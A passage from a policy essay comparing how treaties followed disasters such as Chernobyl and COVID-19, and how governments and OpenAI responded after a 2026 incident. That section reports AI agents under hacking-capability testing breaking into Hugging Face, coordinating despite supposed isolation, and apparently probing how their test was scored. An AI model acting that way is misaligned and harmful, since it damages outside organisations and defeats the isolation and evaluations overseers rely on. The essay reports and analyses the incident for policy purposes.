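| COVID-19, from 2020 | Pandemic agreement in 2025, without enforcement powers or the US | An existing health agency, but a disputed origin and rivalry between the US and China |

The severity of an event does not determine the response. Agreements came fastest when the harm crossed borders, its cause was obvious, both sides already trusted an existing organisation, and workable solutions were available. The International Atomic Energy Agency could draft the two Chernobyl conventions quickly because it already had nuclear experts and lawyers, and because the Soviet Union was a member. These conditions overlap and are drawn from only a few famous cases, so they are a rough guide at best.

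An event may also have a delayed effect. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but American nuclear companies founded an institute in response to inspect one another's plants. After Chernobyl, operators around the world used that institute as a model for an international association. The AI safety institutes could play a similar part after a later accident, provided they still exist and have kept their expertise.

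Compared with these cases, the Bletchley summit did about as well as anyone could expect. ChatGPT had caused no disaster, no international AI agency existed, and the two leading countries were rivals. Under those conditions, a non-binding declaration and a scientific report were a normal result, and China's signature was more than usual.

### An actual breach in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. Unlike the release of ChatGPT, this event had a victim, a cause and a company responsible for it. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

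OpenAI's public position then changed considerably. On 9 September, Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). He wanted common tests, independent assessments and incident reports, with duties only for the few companies building the most capable systems. He also wanted companies to notify any organisation whose security their models had breached. OpenAI endorsed four California bills that day, and Lehane acknowledged that it had declined to endorse some of them before the recent jump in abilities.

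OpenAI had its own reasons to say this, since it had just caused an embarrassing incident and national rules might replace a variety of state ones. Still, it was asking for duties that would apply to itself. It also supported state laws until Congress acted, a change from 2024, when it opposed SB 1047 partly on the ground that such rules should be federal.

The government did less. On 29 September the White House announced its accord with six companies, which was voluntary, like the 2023 commitments. Lehane had asked Congress to act before it adjourned, but by early December Congress had not passed a general law on frontier models.

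In 2026 there was a real breach, the company responsible was asking for regulation, and Washington again began with promises. This makes it harder to blame the weak federal response of 2023 mainly on a lack of evidence. The comparison has limits, because the breach was far smaller than Chernobyl and only five months had passed. Trump was also much more hostile to AI regulation than Biden, and an administration like Biden's might have done more in response to the same incident.

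The proposals had changed little. The pause letter had proposed independent audits, and Biden's order had already required developers to report their tests for hacking ability. Washington and Beijing did agree in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, which resembles the duty to notify neighbours that countries accepted after Chernobyl but is much looser. How much the breach contributed to that agreement is unclear.
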